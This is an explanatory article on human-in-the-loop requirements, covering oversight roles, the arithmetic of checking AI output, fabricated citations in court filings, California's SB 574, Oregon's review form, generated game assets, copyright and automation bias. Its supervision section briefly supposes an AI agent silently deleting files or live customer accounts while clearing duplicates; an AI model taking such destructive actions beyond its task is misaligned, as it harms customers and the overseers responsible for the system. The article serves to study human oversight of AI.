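# Human-in-the-loop requirements: checking AI outputs, supervising AI systems and reserving decisions for people

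## What a human-in-the-loop requirement asks for

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must check what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces, supervise the system while it works, or make a decision in its place. Legislatures write such rules into statutes, and employers include them in staff policies. The rules cover anything from a chatbot's draft email to the choice of a military target. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that call for human oversight of, or involvement in, decisions made with algorithms.

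Most people encounter a human-in-the-loop requirement as an office procedure in which someone has to approve what the software has drafted. University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" gives almost no idea of what that person can see, decide or change. The phrase covers at least three kinds of work.

### Checking, supervising and deciding

The most familiar duty is verification, which means checking an output (anything an AI system produces, whether text, an image, code, a score or a recommendation) against evidence that does not come from the output itself. The Kent post describes a hypothetical university that uses AI to handle student enquiries. The system reads a student's message, assigns it to a category, suggests a priority and drafts a reply. A member of staff then sees a summary and can approve the reply, edit it or refer the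 case elsewhere. If the draft gives a deadline, the member of staff has to verify it against the student's original message and the university's rules. Finding the draft clear and polite is not enough, because it could be both and still give the wrong deadline. A reviewer who sees only the summary cannot verify the draft, because the summary comes from the same system.

Supervision means watching a system while it acts, with the power to stop or correct it. An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of steps with software tools. A company might use one to clear duplicate customer records out of a database. Some of the agent's changes may be hard to undo, so the supervisor has to notice if it starts deleting live accounts and halt it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list the silent editing or deletion of files among the risks of agents.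 They argue that people cannot reliably catch such errors by reviewing outputs alone, so someone has to assess the agent's operations as they happen.

A rule may also reserve the decision itself for a person. For example, an employer's software might score staff and recommend dismissing one of them for poor attendance. Verifying the score establishes that the attendance figures are correct, but it doesn't settle whether to dismiss the employee, who may have a good explanation for the absences. A manager with a duty to decide has to weigh the whole case and treat the score as one piece of evidence. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the similar example of a judge who considers a computed risk of reoffending alongside legal reasoning and a personal impression of the case. They test for this kind of independence by asking whether the person could in principle have reached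 the same judgement by other means.

In practice one person often has several duties. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who works with an AI tool, monitors it for false positives and false negatives, and overrides a reading that puts a patient at risk. Baum and Laux are wary of combining these duties because someone who has to act for the work to move forward is part of the process and may lose the distance needed to criticise it. If an organisation has nobody else to oversee the tool, they suggest a second overseer further up who looks at patterns across many cases.

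### In, on and over the loop

The terms *in the loop* and *on the loop* describe where a person stands in relation to the system's action, rather than the person's duties. A human *in* the loop must approve anything the system does before it takes effect, while a human *on* the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate, which blocks the process until it is opened, and the person on the loop to a switch, which leaves the process running unless someone uses it.

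Requiring a person's approval and allowing a person to veto can look similar on a screen. Baum and Laux find the distinction in a well-known scale of automation from 2000, which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more step up, but Baum and Laux see a change in the kind of role the person has. For example, if the member of staff goes to lunch without responding to the drafted letter, it stays unsent at level 5 but goes to the student at level 6.

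A human *over* the loop decides beforehand whether to use the system, for what, and within which limits, but does not approve or watch individual actions. An expert group advising the EU called a similar position "human in command", which the law firm Pinsent Masons explains as the ability to oversee the system's overall activity and decide whether, when and how to use it. A hospital committee is over the loop when it restricts a diagnostic tool to certain groups of patients.

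| Arrangement | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves or refuses each output or action | Nothing takes effect |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop or change an action | The action goes ahead |
| Human over the loop | Sets the limits, or withdraws the system | The system runs on within its existing limits |
| Right of appeal | Reconsiders a decision after a complaint | The decision stands |

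One system can combine these arrangements. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car changes lanes only after the driver confirms each change (in the loop), chooses its route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. A person can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity in advance.

Policy documents use "in the loop" in different senses, so readers have to check the meaning each time. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), reserves the term for cases where a person validates or corrects before the action. Crootof and colleagues define it as anyone involved in one particular decision made with an algorithm, and they acknowledge that this includes people whom others would place "on the loop". Singapore's data protection commission, in its revised framework (PDPC, 2020), gives the person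 "over the loop" a supervisory role, which is close to what others mean by "on the loop". Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is described. In Crootof and colleagues' example of a lift, no human is in the loop if the task is moving the cabin to a requested floor, but every passenger is if the task includes choosing the floor.

A right of appeal differs from all of these because the person affected starts the process, after the decision has taken effect. It helps only people who know about the decision, suspect a mistake and have the energy to complain. People confuse appeals with human-in-the-loop requirements. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, for example, treats the European right "to obtain human intervention" as a mandate for a human in the loop, while describing the review itself as coming after the event. Baum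 and Laux draw the line more clearly by asking whether a person can intervene before the particular output takes effect. An official who reviews a batch of decisions on Friday, before anyone sends them out, meets that test however long the batch has waited, but a weekly audit of letters already sent fails it because the audit can improve only later letters.

None of these labels describes how attentive the person is. A compulsory sign-off puts someone in the loop even if they approve everything without reading it, which is known as rubber-stamping. The law firm DLA Piper describes workflows in which the governance document names a reviewer who, in daily work, has little time, information or practical authority.

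### Three origins of "the loop"

Part of the confusion comes from the origins of the phrase "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and "the loop" means something different in each.

In aviation and related control engineering, the loop is a circuit between an operator and a machine. Sensors send readings to a controller, which drives the motors, and the next readings show the result. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points to an early diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors that extends this circuit to a human who monitors or reprograms the machine. Research on pilots then added a second meaning, in which the loop carries information. A pilot who is "out of the loop" has lost track of what the aircraft is doing and may be slow to take over when the automation fails. That worry leads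 to the study of automation complacency, the tendency to pay too little attention to a system because it usually works.

In the debate on autonomous weapons, the loop is the sequence that ends in an attack, and the question is whether a person must authorise the attack. Crootof and colleagues report that the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted any definition to focus on selecting and attacking targets and to leave out functions such as navigation. Baum and Laux note that the distinction between being in the loop and being on the loop has an especially long history in this debate because it bears on whether a use of force is lawful.

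Machine learning researchers use "human in the loop" to describe a training cycle in which the system picks out the examples it is least certain about, a person labels them, and the system learns from the labels. The system does not need that person's permission to proceed, and Wilson and colleagues stress that nobody designed learning loops to provide oversight. A supplier who advertises a "human in the loop" may therefore mean only that people helped to train the product.

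With AI agents, the meanings of "human in the loop" have merged. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the same user has to prevent harm, authorise the agent's actions and, often without much thought, supply training material for later models.

Wilson and colleagues would stop using the word "loop" for decisions. A robot's control loop returns to where it started, but a decision about a loan or a job draws on information from many places and does not routinely feed back to them. They think the term lets organisations imply that their systems are safe without showing it, which they call "humanwashing". This criticism applies to much marketing, but it applies less to the distinctions above, because one can ask whether an action waits for a person's approval without describing the process as a loop.

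### Four purposes

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely explain what they want the human to accomplish. They list nine possible roles, some of them unflattering, such as the "warm body" whose presence protects a job. Most of the nine fit under four purposes.

The obvious purpose of a human-in-the-loop requirement is to catch errors. A reviewer may find that an output is factually wrong, reflects a bias in the data, or is sound in general but wrong for the particular case. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a treatment risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one.

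These rules also make someone answerable. A physician who keeps the final say over a computer's recommendation keeps the moral and legal responsibility too. But a person can be blamed for a failure they had no power to prevent. The literature calls such a person a "liability sponge."

Respect for the person affected is a separate reason to require a human. The strong form of this argument is that letting a machine make a weighty decision about someone treats that person as an object, however accurate the machine is. A weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, is that a human can listen, take account of circumstances and give reasons, and that people deserve this when a decision is about them.

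Finally, such rules are meant to keep people in control and preserve their skills. Someone has to be able to take over when a system breaks down, and a required approval can slow a process that would otherwise move too fast for people to keep up. Skill is harder to preserve by rule. Mitchell and colleagues warn that long use of automation erodes the abilities an overseer needs, so a person who only gives approval may keep formal control while losing the competence to exercise it.

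These purposes require different powers. Crootof and colleagues reason that a person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while one who is there to explain the decision needs to understand how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. If the aim is only to have someone to blame, the person just needs to be present.

A case from Michigan shows how widely these purposes can diverge. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud. Without any official taking part, MIDAS flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when they did not reply. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these findings to be wrong, and that 44% of the alleged frauds were still wrong where a human reviewer had been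 involved. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

On paper, at least, that commitment means an official can now be called to account for each accusation. But human review had a poor record of catching errors in the same agency, where more than four in ten reviewed accusations were false. The gap between 93% and 44% can't simply be attributed to the reviewers, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest.

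### Who imposes the requirement

The best-known human-in-the-loop requirements are laws. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and the EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. France bans automated decision-making by its judiciary.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats human oversight as one important safeguard among several that such systems need. The American railway safety authority is more exact. According to Crootof and colleagues, its rules require designers of certain train-control systems to keep the operator "in the loop", in the pilot's sense of the phrase, for at least thirty minutes at a time.

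Courts mostly decide how broadly existing rules apply. The EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Lawsuits can also create new requirements through settlements, as one did in Michigan.

Professional bodies have their own interest in human-in-the-loop requirements. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which casts AI as an assistant to the doctor, and Crootof and colleagues note that doctors value their jobs. The association may still be right about patient safety, but this self-interest is a reason to ask for evidence when a profession says its members must stay involved.

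For many workers, the rule comes from the employer. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, and for one of them it was an explicit company mandate. Many expected to move towards a human on the loop as confidence in the systems grew. Clients can impose the same duty by contract, for instance by making a supplier promise that a qualified person will check every report before delivery. When nobody else has assigned the job, the AI companies assign it to the user. Mitchell and colleagues note that commercial chatbots come with advice to check their answers, but that the means to do so effectively are "virtually absent".

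## Verifying generated documents, images and other assets

Verifying an output requires evidence from outside it, such as a court judgment, the recording of an interview or an artist's contract. Approval, proofreading and editing don't necessarily include verification, though offices often treat them as if they did. A manager can approve a document for release without opening it. Proofreaders look for mistakes in spelling, grammar and layout, while editors consider whether the text makes its point and suits its readers. Editors may also verify a figure by tracing it to its source, but a text can go through many rounds of editing before anyone does this.

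In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) recounts that his book about AI and truth went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes before it came out in May 2026. Five days later, a *New York Times* reporter asked him for the source of one quotation, and he eventually found 26 that did not hold up. The journalist Kara Swisher, for instance, had never said the words he attributed to her.

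Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language. Mistakes such as dead links were easy to catch, but some false quotations that read well got through. He believes the software reworded some quotations during editing. If so, a quotation could have been correct when someone checked it against its source and false by the time it was printed. Quotations therefore have to be checked after the last time anyone runs the text through AI. Rosenbaum is defending his reputation, so his explanation of the errors deserves some caution, but he has no reason to exaggerate their number. For the new edition, he texted Swisher to confirm her words.

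### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a system produces N outputs and a share e of them is wrong. Reviewers look at all of them and catch a share d of the wrong ones, which is their detection rate. They catch N·e·d errors, and the number that remains is

N·e·(1 − d)

Reviewing every output therefore removes every error only if d is 100%.

Whether the review is worth its cost depends on four more quantities. L is the loss that an error causes if it gets through, and c is the cost of one check. Reviewers also reject some outputs that were fine, so f is the share of good outputs they wrongly reject and K is the cost of each such rejection, for example the time a clerk spends rewriting a correct letter. On average a check saves e·d·L per output. It costs c, plus (1 − e)·f·K for the good outputs rejected by mistake. Review pays when

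e·d·L > c + (1 − e)·f·K

This assumes that an error costs nothing to fix once found. If repairs are expensive, one should subtract their cost from L.

An invented example compares two systems that each produce 1,000 outputs, with a reviewer who spends five minutes on each.

| | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 4% | 1% |
| Detection rate (d) | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 10 |
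| Errors caught | 28 | 4 |
| Errors remaining | 12 | 6 |
| Reviewing time | 83 hours | 83 hours |
| Time per error caught | About 3 hours | About 21 hours |

Reviewers detect a smaller share of the better system's errors because people tend to look less carefully when errors are rare. Catching each error therefore takes seven times as long. Without a reviewer, the better system would let through 10 errors, fewer than the 12 that get past the weaker system's reviewer. An organisation with money to spend on accuracy may do better to improve the system than to add reviewers.

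In this example, whether review is worthwhile depends on how much an undetected error costs. Suppose the reviewer costs $30 an hour, so a five-minute check costs $2.50. Suppose also that the reviewer rejects 2% of good outputs, and each mistaken rejection costs $10. Reviewing the weaker system's outputs then saves money if an undetected error costs more than about $96. For the better system, the threshold is about $675. A company using the better system might reasonably stop checking routine product descriptions but continue checking contracts.

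In practice nobody knows e or d exactly, because an organisation sees only the errors its reviewers catch. Catching 28 errors in 1,000 outputs could mean an error rate of 2.8% and perfect detection, or an error rate of 28% and reviewers who miss nine errors in ten. If catches fall from 28 a month to four, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have become inattentive. To find out which, someone has to carefully recheck a sample of the outputs that passed.

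Academic publishing shows how rare errors can be. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports a Columbia University study that found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers that the medical database PubMed indexed in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold rise from one in 2,828 in 2023. Even at the 2026 rate, an editor who spent an hour on each paper's references and never missed a fake would work for almost seven working weeks, on average, to find one paper with fabricated references.

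Errors also cluster, so a quicker check is possible. The same newspaper describes a Korean study of China's space industry with errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references. An editor who looked up three at random would have had about an 82% chance of finding at least one with an error, and could then have checked the rest. But if only one of the 40 had been bad, looking up three would have found it less than 8% of the time.

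### Invented citations in court filings

Courts have the best records of failed verification, because a judge or an opposing lawyer can look up every case that a brief cites. *SB 574* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) explains that a language model generates text by predicting one fragment at a time from patterns in its training data. A California lawyer used ChatGPT for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. The model had produced text that resembled the quotations in real briefs. Reading a brief closely isn't enough to catch such fakes, because they contain no clumsy phrase or odd detail for a proofreader to notice.

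*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous. In June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited invented cases. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the court found bad faith because two lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the judge.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded that it grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December. By 10 October 2026, Vaquill found 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States. Of the American cases, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The yearly count of cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in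 2025 and 361 so far in 2026.

These numbers don't give an error rate, because Charlotin counts decisions in which a court discussed the problem, including some that ended in a warning, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. TypeLaw's *What California SB 574 Means for Attorneys Drafting Briefs with GenAI* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 69% of legal professionals reported using AI tools in their daily work, up from 31% a year earlier. Part of the rise in cases may come from more use rather than worse checking. Still, American lawyers had a duty to stand behind their citations before ChatGPT existed, and hundreds have failed to meet it.

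One of these lawyers had AI review his brief three times but never checked the citations himself. *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York in which he represented the defendant. He found cases through an internet search, and 14 of the 60 he cited did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation, and he then filed a proposed brief with one more.

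Judge Failla accepted that lawyers may research and write with AI. She objected to the lawyer's repeated refusal to verify the results, even though he could use legal research tools through a bar library. If he had looked up the 60 cases there, he would have learned that 14 were missing. Asking a chatbot to review the brief again gave him another generated opinion to verify. Software that looks up each citation in a database of real cases instead checks it against independent evidence.

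The duty to verify extends to tools that search legal databases before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of such tools' answers. The products tested are now at least a year old, and newer versions may do better, but they are not free of errors. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted suppliers.

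Some citation errors take more work to find than others. The quickest check is whether the case exists. Comparing a quotation with the judgment takes longer, and deciding whether the judgment supports the lawyer's argument means reading at least the relevant part. UNC Law Library describes a new state court rule that covers the first two checks by requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill summarises, the judge called it a cover-up when lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported.

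Adding another lawyer doesn't help if that lawyer has no time to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Large firms miss errors too. TypeLaw mentions that Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a court for more than 40.

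Court records also give some idea of L, the loss from an undetected error. Vaquill calculates a median of $3,000 among the American lawyer entries that list a sum of money. That figure mixes penalties with fee awards and leaves out everyone whose fakes went unnoticed, so the average invented citation probably costs its author much less. The worst outcomes go beyond money. An appeals court suspended the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* from practising before it for six months, and *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that a Massachusetts judge removed a lawyer from a case. In *Flycatcher* the client lost by default, and the lawyer had to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had exposed the fakes. The National Law Review suggests that such awards give opponents a financial reason to check each other's filings.

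### California's limit on handing over legal work

In September 2026 California wrote lawyers' duty to verify AI output into a statute, SB 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, which CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) reproduces, forbids attorneys to "delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." Attorneys who use AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct any errors, and must tell the court if they used it for a document they submit. A separate provision bars court filings from containing any citation that a responsible attorney has not personally verified, whether or not it came from AI.

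Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* describes this as a ban on "fully handing over core legal work" such as drafting briefs, and ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) describes it similarly. The word "fully" matters because the legislature did not define delegating the practice of law and plainly expected lawyers to keep using AI as an assistant. A lawyer who has software draft a brief and then checks its arguments and sources is probably within the law, but one who files the draft unchecked is not. Courts will have to decide the cases in between.

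Legislators also weakened the duty before passing the bill. An earlier version required attorneys to have "personally read and verified" every citation, but the final version dropped "read." As worded, it lets an attorney comply by confirming that a case exists and that the quotation matches, without reading enough of the judgment to know whether it helps the client. The federal standard is stricter, at least in New York, where Judge Failla held that submitting cases without reading them is enough to break the rules.

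California enforces the citation duty through its ordinary sanctions for improper filings. When an opponent moves for sanctions or the court raises the matter itself, the lawyer normally has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. This encourages quick correction, but a lawyer caught skipping the check may avoid a penalty by correcting the filing in time. A law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in unusual circumstances, which gives it a reason to set aside time for checking.

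### Consulting reports and newsrooms

Outside court, there is often no opposing party to check a document's citations. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of its fee for a government report on the country's welfare compliance system. The report cited academic works that did not exist and attributed a fabricated quotation to a judge. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knows the field, noticed the errors after the government had published the report. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model.

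The government department maintained that the report's findings and recommendations still stood. That is possible, because consultants may base their conclusions on interviews and system tests and add the references afterwards. But readers use references to judge how careful the rest of the work is, so invented ones give them good reason to check the findings too. A client would be wise to look up a few references before accepting a consultant's report.

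AI errors can get past fact-checkers even in journalism, which has a long tradition of checking. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism* that the *New York Times* printed a quotation from Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, that was actually an AI-generated summary of his views. The summary might have been fair, so an editor who knew Canadian politics could have recognized the views as Poilievre's and approved the quotation. To find the error, the editor would have had to check the wording against a recording or transcript.

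Tobitt also describes an AI-written column that the *Mississippi Free Press*, a non-profit news outlet, published under a fake author's name. The staff became suspicious when the supposed journalist sent an invoice in a different name. They had presumably read the column closely before publishing it, but the invoice was the first evidence from outside the author's own account.

Time may be the hardest constraint in a newsroom. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reports that one person writes more than 50 stories a day for the business news site Quartz. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to choose, produce, check and publish each story. Checking each one for five minutes would take over four hours. This pace leaves little time to find errors, though it does not prove that Quartz's stories contain any.

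### What a written duty can contain

If staff are told only to "check the output", each of them has to decide what that involves. *Human in the loop documentation* (State of Oregon, 2026), a two-page form for the state's agencies dated 16 June 2026, is more specific. It defines review as complete when a responsible person confirms that the output is factually correct, appropriate for its use and something they are willing to stand behind. An agency has to state what reviewers must examine, who may review and who gives final approval. If the use calls for it, the agency also keeps a log of who reviewed what and sets up a way to audit the log.

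For low-risk internal work, the form requires reviewers to scan the output and verify the facts that would cause harm if wrong. It directs them to names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy references, and any conclusions or recommendations. This fits the arithmetic of checking because reviewers spend their time where L is largest. A wrong payment threshold could affect every case that staff handle with it, so checking it is more urgent than correcting a misspelt heading in a memo.

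A list like this is less useful against omissions. If a letter leaves out the deadline for an appeal, it contains no wrong date for the reviewer to find. The California committee raises a similar concern about AI that searches legal documents, which is that people can screen out irrelevant results and still not learn about important material the AI missed. To catch an omission, a reviewer needs to know in advance what the document should contain, or go back to the case file.

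For many uses, Oregon also accepts an existing step, such as signing a document, sending it or closing a ticket, as proof of review instead of requiring a new log. This saves paperwork, but a sent email doesn't show that anyone checked it. Oregon relies on the reviewer's conscience, and asks that before release they can honestly say, "If this is wrong, it's on me." That promise gives a conscientious reviewer a reason to verify the output, but not the time or documents to do so. The form recommends AI systems that supply clear citations and traceable sources. Reviewers still have to open those sources, because the citations are AI output too.

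Oregon allows reviewers to check a sample of repetitive work, such as optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text. Its form does not set a sample size, and a small sample can leave many errors undetected. Suppose an agency converts 10,000 pages, checks 100 at random and finds no errors. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 3% of all the pages, or 300 pages, could still be wrong. If the reviewer notices only 70% of the errors in the sample, the limit rises to about 4%.

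Checking a small sample also leaves almost all the errors uncorrected. If reviewers check a share s of the outputs, the number of errors that remain is N·e·(1 − s·d). With 10,000 pages, an error rate of 2%, a 1% sample and a 70% detection rate, the agency starts with 200 bad pages and can expect to find one or two. The agency uses the sample to decide whether to accept the whole batch, convert it again or check all of it. This suits scanned archives, where most mistakes are minor and someone can correct them later, but not court briefs, where a single invented case can do serious damage. For uses that an agency flags as higher-risk, Oregon requires a more detailed account of the risks and the review, with concrete safeguards.

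### Images and game assets

A reviewer can look up a court case, and can check some images for factual errors, such as a river in the wrong place on a map or a button in a product picture that the product doesn't have. Most illustrations, textures, costumes and background music contain no factual claims, so no record can show whether they are correct. Whether they are good is a matter of taste, and an art director who chooses between two paintings of a dragon is making a decision rather than verifying anything. A reviewer can still verify where an asset came from, whom it resembles and whether it fits with the other assets.

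Most companies check rights first. A reviewer reads the terms of the tool that made the image to see whether they allow commercial use, then searches for existing works that the image resembles. Finding a near-copy of someone's character reveals a problem, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the image is safe to use, because no search covers every existing picture. In the formula, d is low and the reviewer has no good way to measure it.

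A generated face or voice may also resemble a real person whom nobody mentioned in the prompt. Reviewers who recognise the person can ask for consent or change the face or voice. They won't recognise everyone, so a company planning a large advertising campaign has reason to show the image to more people. If a performer agreed to the use of their likeness, the reviewer has to read the contract, because permission to film an actor for one game may not cover a synthetic version in the sequel.

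Consistency is easier to check, provided the reviewer has something to compare with. Artists draw up reference sheets that fix a character's scars, clothing and proportions. A generated portrait may look excellent alone and still put the scar on the wrong cheek or give a medieval soldier a zip. A reviewer who approves images one at a time, without the reference sheet or the neighbouring scenes, cannot catch these errors, so reviewers need to see the whole set.

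Finally, generated work can contain leftovers that were meant to be replaced or removed. Developers fill an unfinished game with placeholders, temporary assets that they intend to replace. Similarly, National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a brief in a New York case that still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text." Searching for such phrases takes seconds. Finding a generated texture among thousands of finished ones is much harder, but if artists label temporary files when they make them, a simple search of the game's files before release can find every one.

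The French studio Sandfall Interactive released its role-playing game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* in 2025 with some AI-generated placeholder textures still in it, and replaced them within days. That December the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from the game, including Game of the Year. The organisers did not accept games made with generative AI, and they said Sandfall had declared when it entered that none was used.

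Supporters of the decision can argue that the rule covered all of development and that the studio had agreed to it. Other entrants had presumably worked within the same limit. The studio's defenders can reply that the textures were temporary, that players saw them only by mistake and that people made the art for which the game won praise. The two sides disagree about whether a generated asset matters because of what reaches the player or because someone used the tool at all, which a closer look at the textures could not have settled.

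Steam, the online games store owned by Valve, puts more weight on what reaches the player. Developers have to disclose AI-generated content, and customers can read the disclosure on the store page. Valve distinguishes content made during development from content that a game generates during play, and for the latter it asks what safeguards stop the game from producing illegal material. A studio that replaces a generated placeholder before release has nothing to declare under an approach like this, though the same placeholder disqualifies the game under the Indie Game Awards' rule.

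Publishers of text have similar disputes. Information Age's *Academic defends AI-written article* reports that the *Sydney Morning Herald* retracted an opinion piece because its author, Professor Cath Ellis of Western Sydney University, had not disclosed using AI to write it. She had uploaded 40,000 words of her own material to the chatbot Copilot and maintained that she had written the piece "with" AI, not that AI had written it. The complaint was about how she produced the article, so the newspaper did not need to find a false statement in it.

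*The Guardian* had run the piece through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. The university reasonably objected that such programs cannot determine whether a particular use of AI was appropriate. A detector may suggest that a machine produced certain sentences, but it can't show which ideas came first or what the author had agreed with the publisher. Drafts, prompts and file histories are better evidence, but people have to save them while they work. Otherwise, a studio filling in an awards form will have to rely on its artists' memories.

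### Human authorship

The same records help establish what a company can own. American copyright law protects only works by human authors. In a 2025 report on AI, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current tools enough control over an image to make them its author. People can still claim copyright in their own work where it remains visible in the result, and in their creative changes to generated material or creative arrangements of it.

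The Office had already made this distinction in 2023 for *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. It protected the text the human author had written and the way she had selected and arranged the words and pictures, but refused to protect the individual generated images.

Review therefore does little to establish copyright unless the reviewer also creates something. An art director who asks for 200 portraits of a queen, rejects 199 and approves the last is not the author of that portrait, even if her review took a day and prevented a dozen mistakes. If an artist then repaints the queen's face and designs her crown by hand, the studio can claim copyright in those contributions but not in the generated background, which a competitor might be free to copy.

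This gives a studio a commercial reason to have people do more than approve generated images. Requiring a person to sign off on every image may prevent a lawsuit over someone's likeness, but approval alone does not give the studio copyright in the image. To register a work, the applicant must disclose any more-than-trivial generated material to the Copyright Office and claim only the human contribution. The artist's sketches and layered files are the best evidence of what a person contributed.

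## Automation complacency and automation bias

Many of the errors in court briefs and news stories got through because nobody compared the text with a source. But people also miss errors while looking for them, and psychologists have studied why since the 1940s. They describe two failures that lower a reviewer's detection rate. Automation complacency is the inattention that a usually reliable system encourages, and automation bias is letting an automated recommendation replace one's own weighing of the evidence.

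### Where the two part

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency towards complacency, gives three conditions that most definitions of complacency share: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. The third condition means that whether someone counts as complacent depends partly on luck, because a supervisor who looks away while nothing goes wrong doesn't meet it.

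Automation bias is a failure of judgement in which people use a machine's answer as a shortcut. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the usual definition, from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

Automation complacency can occur whenever a person supervises a system, but automation bias occurs only when the system gives advice. A supervisor who reads email while an AI agent deletes live customer accounts is complacent, even though the agent recommended nothing. A manager shows automation bias by studying an employee's attendance record, seeing the doctor's note that explains the absences, and still dismissing the employee because the software advised it. The manager paid attention but gave the recommendation too much weight.

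Automation complacency takes time to develop because people have to learn that a system is reliable, but automation bias can appear the first time someone uses a system. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* attributes this bias to the "mere presence" of an automated system, possibly because accepting an answer takes less effort than working one out.

Both failures can produce errors of omission and commission. As Mosier and her colleagues use the terms, an omission error happens when a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error happens when a person follows wrong advice. For example, a radiologist makes an omission error by missing a tumour that the software failed to mark, and a commission error by ordering a biopsy of healthy tissue that the software marked. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* instead describes an omission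 as a failure to act on an accurate signal, such as ignoring a genuine alarm, so omission counts from two studies may measure different things.

Errors of omission may be harder to prevent. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. To check an all-clear, a doctor has to examine the whole scan rather than just the area a warning would flag.

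### From radar watches to decision aids

The research began before people used AI, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why wartime radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In his best-known test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock face in even steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites later studies which suggest that nobody can sustain this kind of attention well for hours.

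Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) described the problem in industrial plants. Designers automated a process because they considered the operator unreliable, then expected the same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it failed. Taking over required skills that the operator no longer had a chance to practise.

Ten years later, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested whether steady reliability makes people worse at monitoring automation. In their flight simulation, people who had other tasks to perform caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. People whose only job was to monitor the automation did well. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who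 did the task by hand.

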